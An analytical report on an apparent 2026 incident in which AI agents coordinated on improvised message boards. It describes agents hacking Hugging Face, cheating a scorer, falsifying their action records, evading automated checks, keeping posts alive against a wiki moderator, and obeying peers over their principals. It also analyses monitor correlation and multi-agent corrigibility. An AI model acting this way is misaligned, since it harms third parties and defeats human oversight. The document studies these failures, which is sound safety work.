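The agents generally knew that they were going beyond their task. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. Some agents questioned whether the hack was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was outside its scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

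A message from a peer could be enough to overcome an agent's reservations. One agent wanted to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because it recognized this would do real harm. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission: "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" The agent that wrote "GO" had no authority over Hugging Face's servers or the first agent's task.

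Some agents refused. One reasoned, "Current board shows people gaining HF worker RCE, clearly unethical. We won't", using "RCE" for the ability to run commands on Hugging Face's machines. Another decided that a peer's activity was malicious and stayed away from it. At some points, agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Neither investigation gives a total for the refusals. More than 90% of the agents already on the board joined the attack, and some of the rest may just have kept working on their own tasks.

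More often, agents objected to one tactic and carried on with the rest. An agent with access to someone's email account wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked the board to approve or veto the plan. A peer vetoed it, and the agent dropped it. The vetoing agent had the same name on the board as the one that found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers, so it apparently thought deceiving a person by email was worse than breaking into a company.

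A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Some raised the alarm on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. In the Google DeepMind study of mathematical proofs, agents had a channel for complaints, and many protested. A clear way to report might therefore have prompted more objections here, though the tasks and models were too different for a firm comparison.

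### Whom the agents tried to deceive

The agents put much more effort into deceiving automated systems than into deceiving people. They often reasoned about how to get past security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Agents also developed ways to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small tests of these methods. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents all said they did this to satisfy a check they imagined would be run on their transcripts.

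The agents rarely reasoned about avoiding human notice, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to thwart its human reviewers. Their clearest attempts to mislead people targeted Hugging Face, where they attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files.

These searches could have missed subtler attempts, especially since the analysis agents sometimes described deceptive acts too kindly. One did not make clear that a misleading description was deceptive. It is also possible that the agents using the board rarely thought about humans because no human had interfered with them. The board ran for days before anyone at OpenAI stepped in, so they had little to evade.

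### The German wiki

A few weeks earlier, a human had already interfered with agents on DseWiki, a wiki for German-speaking programmers that hardly anyone still edited. According to tbreak, agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on May 11 and succeeded on May 24. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, of the AI safety foundation Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd later uncovered this activity, according to Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*. They found about 18,000 posts, while Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits.

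At first the agents mostly posted lists of links. In June they began to address one another, pool their answers and share ways around restrictions. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the wiki as a place where thousands of agents traded answers on a timed test. The busiest period began on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week.

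A human moderator first cleaned up the agents' posts on June 2. On June 19, according to Willison, agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order. They made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ", which would come last in the alphabet, and one posted a notice telling the others where to look if a page vanished. In effect, the agents worked together against a person who was trying to remove their posts.

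But the notice referred only to a "cleanup/deletion sweep", so the agents may have thought they were dealing with an automatic process. They also announced their countermeasure on a page the moderator could read, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were conspiring carefully. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose the episode at the time. According to NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki*, the company later acknowledged a "wiki incident" and said that its agents had written to "several internet sites". Within hours of the Reuters story in early September, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing more of these sites, which he had found by having his own AI agent search for traces of OpenAI's agents.

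There is much less public evidence about the wiki than about Hugging Face, because no outside investigator has published the agents' chains of thought. That evidence still shows that the July message board was not an isolated event. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards of various kinds since at least May.

### Accounts left for other agents

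A third case involved a model from another company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times in July with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and affected real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

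In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent worked mostly by itself. But one agent also posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It left instructions for using the accounts and materials it had created, which later agents found and used. Anderson describes this as Mythos 5 agents coordinating across separate test runs.

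That description is fair, but the agents cooperated on a far smaller scale than at OpenAI. The description rests largely on one agent's offer and on the agents that accepted it. The runs also overlapped, so the agent that made the offer may have hoped for help in return, whereas the OpenAI agents that left scripts behind could expect nothing back.

The circumstances were partly the same as in ExploitGym. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the test. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because in some runs an agent broke the limits even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

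## Did cooperative training cause the behavior seen in 2026?

Cooperative training probably helped cause the behavior seen in 2026. OpenAI believes that agents began to contact one another through improvised channels because it had trained its models to collaborate. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a review of old training runs rather than an experiment. OpenAI's explanation also doesn't account for why some agents risked their own scores for others, and there are several rival explanations for that.

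### What OpenAI claims

OpenAI trains its leading models to work with a collaboration tool, which lets a model start a small number of subagents and exchange messages with them. While investigating the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found rare cases in which agents had communicated during training even though the tool was switched off. OpenAI believes this began as generalization from training with the tool, in which the models applied behavior that was rewarded in one setting to others.

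Communication between agents often started by accident. An agent would write a note in a shared system, usually as a reminder to itself or to test what the system could do. Another agent would find the note, infer that it wasn't alone, and start using the system to reach others. Training then reinforced this behavior, which OpenAI thinks made it easier for agents to think of building a message board in July.

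OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident and attributes only one of them, unauthorized communication, to multi-agent training. The other three are reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, and agents adopting one another's goals.

The training that OpenAI describes also differs a lot from the July board. With the tool, one agent starts a few helpers, they all work on the same task, and they communicate through a channel that OpenAI provides. On the board, hundreds of agents with different tasks used a channel they had made themselves. To explain their behavior, a habit learned with the tool would have to generalize to these very different conditions.

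OpenAI doesn't describe how it computed the rewards. An orchestrator's reward presumably depended on its subagents' work, so the training was very likely cooperative in some way. It is unknown whether the subagents shared that reward, or whether OpenAI ever trained groups of agents on their combined score. OpenAI removed some details of the internal model's training from the report by Wijk and colleagues to protect its intellectual property. However, a researcher told them that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents treated messages on the board as instructions.

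### How good is the evidence?

OpenAI used AI monitors to search the chains of thought from one training run that contributed to the internal model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant during the run, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI plotted the serious cases on an enlarged scale, so they probably remained rare.

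That rise may have causes other than multi-agent training. Agents kept adding to the message board during May and June, so later agents may have found more data to take and more peers to share it with, even if their inclinations hadn't changed. The monitors also found that agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during training, and sharing data may have been part of that trend.

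OpenAI also trained the internal model during the weeks when its agents had a working message board and unauthorized internet access. By July, the model may have been repeating behavior that had already earned it reward rather than generalizing from the official tool.

Such practice could teach agents to share even if each one was rewarded only for its own results. To illustrate what it saw, OpenAI made up a message in which an agent gives the answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. Giving the answer doesn't raise that agent's own score, but if it makes other agents more likely to reply, training on individual reward will favor messages that offer an answer along with the request. Agents might have first got the idea of sharing from multi-agent training, and ordinary training could then have developed much of the behavior.

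The incident also allows a crude comparison between two models. OpenAI searched for agents that had interacted with the main board and gave Wijk and colleagues the transcripts of 1,074 agents running on the internal model and 122 running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 95% of the roughly 700 attackers ran on the internal model, so about 62% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of Sol's. We would expect this difference if training for collaboration mattered. But OpenAI had also trained the internal model for persistence, and the two groups may have had different budgets and starting times.

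### A shared interest in cheating

Perhaps the agents didn't care about each other. Many had impossible tasks, all faced the same scorer, and a way of cheating it that worked for one agent would probably work for the rest. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar view. It says the agents were certain they would be graded only on achieving the goal, even if that meant hacking third parties or pressuring peers into self-sacrifice.

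This explains why almost all the tasks discussed on the board were ones no OpenAI model had solved, and why 97 of the 100 attackers in the sample wanted to learn about the scorer or gain access to it. It also explains why agents joined an attack that seemed unlikely to help much with their particular task, since many of them had nothing better to try.

But agents that cared only about their own scores should have tried to free-ride. Once somebody posts a general cheat, every agent can use it, so a selfish agent would wait for others to do the risky work. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. Agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, but they also took on general jobs without much thought about whether they would benefit.

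Some agents helped others even when they no longer needed anything themselves. One had already extracted the flag from its target program when it posted on the board that this flag matched the one the others had calculated. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later said in an interview that some agents that had solved their tasks legitimately still found the board and helped. Posting a message takes very little effort, but an agent with no interest in the others' success would have had no reason to do it.

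### How much does a sacrifice reveal?

The agents that risked their own tasks seem to offer the best evidence of concern for others. The strength of that evidence depends on what the agents thought they were giving up.

Suppose an agent has a chance q of passing its own task. It can give up that chance for an experiment that would let B other agents pass, on average. Let w be the weight it puts on another agent's success compared with its own, so that w is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent that counts everyone equally. The agent should run the experiment when

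wB > q, that is, when w > q/B.

An agent that puts its own chance of passing at 1% and expects to save five others will volunteer if w, the weight it gives each of them relative to itself, is above 0.002. An agent with a 50% chance would need a weight fifty times as high, above 0.1. Most of the agents that volunteered in July seem to have believed they had little or no chance left, so a little goodwill could explain why they volunteered. A habit of going along with requests could also explain it.

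The agent that first proposed the scorer scripts is more informative because it still thought it could pass. It estimated a 20% risk to its own task and a 5% chance of helping. An agent that weighed everyone equally should have gone ahead if success would have saved more than four others, since 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. Hundreds of agents were looking for a way past the scorer, but this agent deleted the script.

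This is evidence against a strong drive to maximize the group's success, but it isn't conclusive. The agent may have thought the board already had the evidence it needed. It is also unclear from the agent's reasoning whether the 5% referred to help for the group or for itself. If the agent meant only itself, it left the others out of its final calculation.

### Did the agents learn to maximize a team reward?

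Some commentators suspect that OpenAI trained agents in groups where each agent submitted its own answer but was rewarded based on the group's total. Such training can favor a sacrifice when the tasks are hard, as in the earlier scout example. The agents shared no reward during the July test, but on this account they kept doing what had worked in training. That would explain why they seemed so excited to find each other, why agents that had finished still helped, and why none seemed to free-ride.

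If this is right, an agent's willingness to sacrifice should depend on how much it thinks others will gain, whether or not anyone asks. Some of the record fits this prediction. On July 9, several agents set up scripts to report on the scorer soon after a peer suggested the idea, before the successor to PHASEONE10841 had assigned any recruiters. Agents that left such scripts behind sometimes reasoned that they would never see the result but that sending it would be altruistic. The agent that tried to put off its promised experiment for two hours eventually weighed the low value of its own run against the value to many others, and concluded that sacrifice was better overall.

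However, the training OpenAI has described wouldn't teach this directly. Like the subagents in *WideSeek-R1*, a subagent started through the collaboration tool normally has no score of its own to give up. OpenAI's Dota 2 work shows that the company knows how to share rewards within a team, but that is weak evidence of how it trained a language model seven years later.

Experiments give only modest support to the idea that cooperative training caused the behavior. The teams in *Avalon-M1* offered each other more help as training went on, but they didn't become steadily more generous or self-sacrificing in unfamiliar games. Anthropic's agents often clashed, which suggests that capable agents don't automatically work well together. But their tasks were so different that this is weak evidence about OpenAI's training.

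### Or did they learn to follow instructions?

A rival account also starts from multi-agent training but doesn't require agents to value the group. A subagent can do its job without knowing how its part fits into the whole. It follows the orchestrator's instructions, and when the orchestrator gives the right answer, the subagent gets part of the credit. After enough training, the subagent may treat instructions it finds in its surroundings as its goal. It could then serve the group without estimating what would be good for the group, and false instructions could lead it astray.

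This explanation holds only if the training rewards subagents for the orchestrator's success. *WideSeek-R1* and M-GRPO both do this, while Moonshot's method doesn't train the subagents. OpenAI's method isn't public.

If agents had learned to obey, they should make sacrifices when told to, even if the benefit to others is doubtful. The recruiters' success fits this well. The agent that later tried to delay its experiment had first agreed to take part, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." The poisoned agent with a very large budget hesitated until its peers told it to go ahead.

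But the agent that invented the scorer scripts did so without orders, and only 25 of the 100 attackers in the sample cited an assignment or a division of labor. Agents on the board also vetoed plans, ignored requests to pause, and argued about tactics. The recruiters didn't rely on orders alone either. The reluctant agent's peer also gave it reasons to keep its promise, which an agent that simply obeyed wouldn't have needed.

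Agents could also have learned to obey without any multi-agent training. Companies train chatbots to follow users' instructions, and attackers have long exploited this by hiding commands in web pages and documents. The same training may explain why OpenAI's agents took "GO" from a peer as permission. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. That would help if obedience was the problem, but it would probably help less if the agents had come to value each other's success.

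### Do copies cooperate because they expect to act alike?

Most of the agents on the board were copies of one model. An agent that knows this might reason that if it cooperates, the other copies probably will too. So even a selfish agent could have a reason to cooperate.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a 20-round public goods game to test whether models behave differently when told they are playing against themselves. In each round, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players.

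With two players, each point in the pool returns 0.8 points to each of them. A selfish player that treats the other's choice as fixed loses 0.2 for every point it contributes. Suppose instead that it expects its copy to contribute ρ more points for every extra point it puts in itself. It then gains

0.8(1 + ρ) − 1

per point, which is positive when ρ is above 0.25. So if models reason this way, selfish players should contribute more when they believe that they are facing a copy. Players that already want the best result for both should contribute everything anyway, so it should make little difference to them.

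In the first two studies, GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3. Long and Teplica told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed, on average, when told it was playing itself.

| Model | Both favor the group, first study | Both favor the group, second study | Both selfish, first study | Both selfish, second study |
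|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first study, selfish players contributed two to three points more, as copy reasoning predicts, but players told to favor the group contributed less, which it doesn't predict. For the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models each round who they were playing, and stopped asking for their reasoning. The increase among selfish players mostly disappeared, and two of the models now contributed less.

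In the third study, four real copies of each model played together. With four players, each point contributed returns only 0.4 to each of them, so a selfish player gains from contributing only if it expects stronger matching, with ρ above 0.5. When told that they were playing themselves, selfish copies of Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more, those of Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant change, and those of Llama 4 started to hold back earlier in the game. When the instructions favored the group, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 both contributed more.

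Commentators on the July incident have summarized this study inconsistently, probably because its results were mixed. Telling models that the other player was a copy changed their behavior, but whether they cooperated more or less depended on the model and the wording. Long and Teplica weren't sure why, since the models seldom commented on playing themselves. The results make it hard to argue that models generally cooperate more with their copies, but they don't rule out that the newer models of 2026 do.

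One commentator on the incident tried a small version of the game with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol behaved only slightly differently from GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller and older model, and the commentator took this as evidence against both copy reasoning and team training. That conclusion seems too strong, because nearly all the attackers ran on the internal model, which outsiders can't test. Contributions to a common pool may also be a poor sign of team training, since in *Avalon-M1* contributions rose and then fell sharply while the same team training continued.

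The record of July contains little evidence of copy reasoning. Agents on the internal model worked with agents on Sol. When agents called one another "exact duplicates", they meant that they had the same task. Their stated reasons for joining the attack included helping peers and returning favors, but not an expectation that copies would choose alike. Copy reasoning also doesn't easily explain the behavior of agents whose runs were about to end, since they couldn't gain from what their copies did next.

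A more elaborate version avoids this problem. An agent could choose the rule it would want all its copies to follow if it didn't yet know which copy it would be. That rule would require an agent to make a sacrifice whenever the other copies gained more than it lost. But an agent that maximized the team's total payoff would do the same, so observers couldn't tell from its behavior which explanation was right.

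### Could the agents have lost track of who was who?

Another suggestion is that agents don't clearly separate their own text from another agent's. The reward in training changes the model, not one particular agent, and the model learns to write whatever text leads to success. This process doesn't obviously require a firm sense of self. When an agent reads a peer's message that seems relevant to its work, it may continue from that message as if it were its own notes.

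This would explain how quickly agents took up one another's goals. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had drifted from its original task into work for the swarm. Although the analysis agents weren't part of the board, some made a similar mistake by taking on the point of view of the agents they were studying.

On the other hand, agents on the board kept careful track of their own names, budgets and tasks, and some worried that others were impersonating them. They often wrote "we", but such words did not always refer to the group. The poisoned agent with the large budget reasoned, "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance?" By "our chance" it meant its own, which it was weighing against the team's gain. Agents may have distinguished only weakly between themselves and others at times, but this one did so clearly when its interests conflicted with the team's.

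### Are capable agents just more cooperative?

*Glimpses of superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the agents had understood, as successful founders do, that a great team is the fastest way to reach an important goal. It describes this as a sign of intelligence that generalizes. If so, more capable models should cooperate better.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested eight models in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* and found that more capable models did not consistently cooperate more. They built a game in which agents lost nothing by helping, and they told the agents to help. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Both are much older than the models in the July incident, so newer models may behave differently.

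Agents might also have learned kindness from human writing, since some of them reasoned about fairness and altruism. But their concern rarely extended to the people at Hugging Face, possibly because peers were on the board asking for help while the humans were out of sight. I find this plausible, and another agent did object when a plan involved emailing a particular person. Still, ordinary kindness at best partly explains why the group kept attacking a company it had no quarrel with.

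### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these accounts answer different questions, so several can be right. Impossible tasks explain why agents wanted to cheat. Multi-agent training and weeks of practice on earlier boards explain why they looked for each other. A habit of following instructions, perhaps combined with a weak sense of whose goals were whose, explains why a peer's "GO" could overcome an agent's doubts. Agents giving a little weight to each other's success explains why they shared so freely.

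Team reward and obedience are more directly competing explanations, because they give different reasons for the agents' sacrifices. But the agent that tried to delay its experiment reasoned first about obeying and later about the benefit to others, so both could have influenced the same decision.

There is a fairly good case that multi-agent training caused the agents to communicate, but a much weaker one that it caused their sacrifices. Most of the agents that made sacrifices thought they were giving up almost nothing, so their behavior can be explained without supposing that OpenAI trained them on a team's total score. OpenAI may have done so, but the July record would look much the same if it had only trained orchestrators and subagents and then let the agents practice on an unauthorized board.

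### An experiment that would separate them

A developer could train three copies of one model on the same tasks. The first copy would work alone for its own reward. The second would train as an orchestrator with subagents, all sharing credit for one answer. The third would train in teams whose members each submit an answer and receive the team's total reward. The developer would then test all three on new tasks, with a message board but no shared reward.

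The test tasks must be solvable, so that agents have something to lose. The developer would also need to vary whether a peer orders a sacrifice, how much others would gain, and whether those others run on the same model. The explanations then predict different choices:

| What drives the agent | An order, but little benefit to others | Large benefit to copies, but no order | Large benefit to agents on another model, but no order |
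|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | Refuses | Sacrifices | Probably sacrifices |
| Obedience | Sacrifices | Refuses | Refuses |
| Copy reasoning (elaborate version) | Refuses | Sacrifices | Refuses |
| Shared interest in cheating | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

An agent that doesn't clearly distinguish itself from its peers would make nearly the same choices as an obedient agent. The developer could test for the difference by letting an agent read a peer's private plan that contains no requests. An obedient agent should ignore the plan, while an agent that confuses the peer's text with its own might start carrying it out.

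Comparing the three copies would show where the behavior came from. If only the team-trained copy made sacrifices for large benefits, team reward would be the likely cause. If all three behaved alike, the cause would have to be something they shared, such as the original model's training on human writing or on users' requests.

OpenAI might be able to run an easier test, because it kept saved versions of the internal model's family in restricted storage. If these include versions from before the first note on May 12, OpenAI could give them access to a message board and see whether they already tried to recruit, obey or help one another. That would help distinguish what the model learned in official multi-agent training from what it picked up on the unauthorized board.

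## What does trained cooperation change for human oversight?

Trained cooperation makes it riskier to oversee a group of agents one agent at a time. Developers mostly test single agents, use AI systems to check other AI systems, and count on staff to stop a run when something looks wrong. All of this is harder when agents are inclined to help one another. Good behavior in a solo test is then weaker evidence of how the group will behave, a monitor may side with the agent it is watching, and an agent may obey a peer that no human put in charge.

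### Safe agents can form an unsafe group

A corrigible agent lets humans correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows why an agent might have its own reasons to be corrigible. The agent in the paper aims to satisfy the human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off.

Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly would allow the action only when it helps, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The agent therefore prefers to wait, and would still do so if the human made mistakes less than 40% of the time.

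*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that would each wait when alone may refuse to wait when together. In its example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they split one budget. Each agent expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose it. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. The table shows how much the first agent expects to gain from each choice.

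| First agent's choice | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Switch off | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

With the second agent off, the first prefers to wait, so it would pass a corrigibility test run on it alone. But if the second agent is on, the first does better by acting, whatever the second does. Once the first acts, the second also does better by acting, so both launch their campaigns without asking. Each acts because the manager might run only the other campaign if it waits.

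The gaps in the table are small enough that slightly different numbers could reverse the result, but the problem isn't confined to this example. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility carries over from the agents to the group when the values of their actions add up, and that even a small departure from this can break it. In one case, an agent waits as long as it expects its action to add no more than 0.5, so an agent that expects to add 0.4 will wait. If the two agents' actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, the agent expects to add 0.55 when the other one acts, so it acts without asking. Developers build teams largely because the members' work is worth more together than apart, so values that only add up may be uncommon in practice.

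The agents in this model don't communicate, let alone collude. They and the human all receive the same payoff, much as they would under full team reward, and they disagree only about how large it will be. Shared reward therefore doesn't solve the problem, but the result isn't evidence that cooperative training causes it. Cooperation might help. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues described two countries' cyberdefense systems, which each receive a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. Each system does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do. Systems that could talk and trusted each other would probably agree to wait, though the same trust would help them bypass the humans if that gave them a higher payoff.

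Tasks that are harmless individually can also add up to something harmful. Anderson describes an espionage campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group had Claude split the operation into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch harmful work divided this way. The plotters were human, and the agents weren't colluding. But the agents were willing to do one part without knowing the whole, and that willingness is also what makes an agent useful as a subagent.

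### Failures that happen together

A common safeguard is to ask several AI systems the same question, or to have one system check another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the classical results behind these methods assume the systems make independent errors, but language-model agents often share training data and fail in similar ways. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) says it is no longer a conjecture that agents built on the same model may fail together.

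Take five agents that are each wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 16.3% of the time, and all five are wrong only 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If they always make the same errors, both figures are 30%. Now suppose they give identical answers on a share s of the questions and answer independently on the rest. All five are then wrong with probability

0.3s + 0.3⁵(1 − s).

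When s is just 0.1, this comes to 3.2%, about 13 times the figure for independent agents.

Agents can also reach agreement by talking. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) considers five agents that form independent opinions, then average them and all adopt the result. Their shared answer is wrong 16.3% of the time, less often than a single agent's would be. But an overseer who sees five matching answers and assumes that the agents never spoke would put the chance that all five are wrong at 0.24%, underestimating the risk by a factor of about 67.

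Correlation does more damage between an agent and its monitor. Suppose an agent misbehaves on a fraction p of its tasks, and the monitor would overlook misbehavior on a fraction q of them. If ρ is the correlation between these two failures, both happen on a fraction

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

of tasks. Let p be 1% and q be 10%. Over 10,000 tasks, the agent misbehaves 100 times, and the monitor has blind spots on 1,000 tasks.

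| Correlation ρ | Cases of misbehavior missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 70 |
| 0.3 | more than 99 |

Even a correlation of 0.3 makes the monitor almost useless here, because misbehavior is rare enough that the monitor's blind spots can cover nearly every case of it. Adding more copies of the same monitor wouldn't help much. Three monitors that each miss 10% of cases would together miss only 0.1% if their errors were independent, but they would still miss 10% if their blind spots were identical.

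Copies of a model can share blind spots even when they aren't inclined to help each other. The agents that analyzed the July transcripts ran on one of the models involved and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. A monitor inclined to protect other agents would be worse, because it would fail when there was something to report. Nobody appears to have measured how much team training raises the correlation between agents and their monitors.

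Many agents might also change their behavior at about the same time. Anderson warns of "sudden turns", in which an idea spreads from agent to agent, or many agents encounter the same trigger in something they share, such as a company's code. These agents wouldn't need a secret goal lasting from task to task, so a developer that tests only for secret goals could miss the danger. But Anderson also cites a study that found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is easy to contain for now. Most of the agents on the July message board did join the attack, but many had found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easier to persuade than a random group of agents.

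### AI systems as checks on one another

The engineer Eric Drexler is more optimistic about using AI systems to check each other. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could use even very capable systems they don't trust, because collusion among the systems is easy to prevent. A developer could ask the same question of several systems with different training, knowledge and goals, and have other systems criticize the answers. The developer could also reward systems for exposing faults and keep them from remembering earlier rounds. To deceive people, the systems would have to settle on the same lie without conferring, and each would have to expect that no other would expose it, since a single honest critic could do so.

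*Artificial Organisations* (2026) gives this view some practical support. It describes a system that relies on how its agents are organized rather than on each agent being reliable. The system completed 474 writing and curation projects. When asked for a literature review that was impossible to write, it first tried to fabricate one, but over five rounds it moved toward refusing and suggesting alternatives without being instructed to. However, the tasks were small, and catching a careless fabrication is much easier than breaking up deliberate collusion.

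The main counterargument is that misaligned systems might ally against humans even if they have nothing else in common. They could negotiate with each other much faster than with people, and might find ways to verify each other's promises that aren't available to people. Colonial history, a popular analogy, supports both sides. Rival empires sometimes agreed to divide territory, harming the inhabitants, but they also fought one another, and some local peoples gained by choosing the right ally.

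Both sides of this debate mostly assume that AI systems have no prior ties and cooperate only when it benefits them. Trained cooperation would make an alliance easier, because agents might help one another without negotiating. In July, agents running on two different models worked together with very little bargaining. But both models came from OpenAI, so they were less varied than the systems Drexler has in mind.

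The July record also casts doubt on how much humans can rely on a single honest critic. None of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board told a human what was happening. If each agent had even a 1% chance of reporting, independently of the others, the probability of no reports would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 6 in a million. So either the agents' decisions were strongly correlated or each agent was extremely unlikely to report. However, nobody had asked these agents to check each other, and they had no obvious way to raise an alarm, so this isn't a fair test of Drexler's proposal.

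Other evidence supports Drexler. In Cahyono's experiments, copies with no memory of earlier collusion always refused to join in, which suggests that keeping systems from remembering earlier rounds can prevent collusion. Variety among models can also help, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down the secret alliances that GPT-4.1 offered it. A monitor could also learn to cooperate with its human overseer rather than with other AI systems. Drexler's checks should work best when the monitor has never shared a reward with the agents it watches.

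### When agents take orders from each other

A subagent gets its instructions from another AI system, whereas overseers usually assume that an agent's instructions come from its developer or user. If training taught the subagent to carry out whatever instructions it received, it may not check whether a human wanted the work done.

After the July incident, OpenAI concluded that its agents were "not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with". The agent that treated a peer's "GO" as permission had understood its instructions but set them aside, even though the peer had no authority over it.

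Stopping the agent that gave an order doesn't cancel the order. The attack's main coordinators had all stopped running by early on July 12, but other agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out the next day. Mistakes can also spread widely. In a small sample by Wijk and colleagues, nearly a third of the agents had received work from one coordinator, directly or through others. An error by that coordinator, or a false message in its name, could therefore have reached a large part of the group.

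Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks subagent training was important in making its agents defer to others. He would find this less worrying than if they had learned to defer as a general strategy for earning reward. That seems right, since a developer can more easily change one kind of training than a strategy that earns reward in many kinds. He suspects that Anthropic trains subagents similarly, which might help explain why its Mythos 5 agents also coordinated across test runs, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

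Teaching agents to ignore one another would make delegated work impossible. Agents that resist outside influence could also become harder for humans to correct. Anderson warns that training agents to withstand exploitation by others may make them hold more tightly to their current goal. An agent that ignored every peer on the message board might also be slow to accept a change of plan from its own user. Deference can help an overseer, since an agent that stops when a peer posts HOLD might also stop when a human does, but anyone else who can write on the board could stop it the same way.

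### Warnings that didn't lead to action

People at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board well before the attack on Hugging Face. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using it and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Staff traced the scan to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking test, and found that its agents were using the package service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

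The July 4 outage prompted another investigation. This time, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the package service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed several weaknesses. But the leaders still didn't know about the board, and testing resumed on July 7.

*Safety's Second Way*, a post that uses the incident to criticize AI safety research more broadly, blames too much focus on single agents and argues that OpenAI failed to monitor known multi-agent risks even after seeing them in its own systems. The focus on single agents probably explains part of what went wrong. A note in a package service looks trivial to someone considering only the agent that wrote it, but it is much more serious if thousands of other agents can read it and many are inclined to answer. However, the staff who investigated on June 27 had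 already recognized the message board, so poor escalation seems at least as important.

OpenAI also had AI monitors that might have caught the attack early. Before the incident, it used them to read the chains of thought from many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not from the July tests. OpenAI later concluded that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That alert would have come by about July 10, some nine days before the one that led OpenAI to discover the attack.

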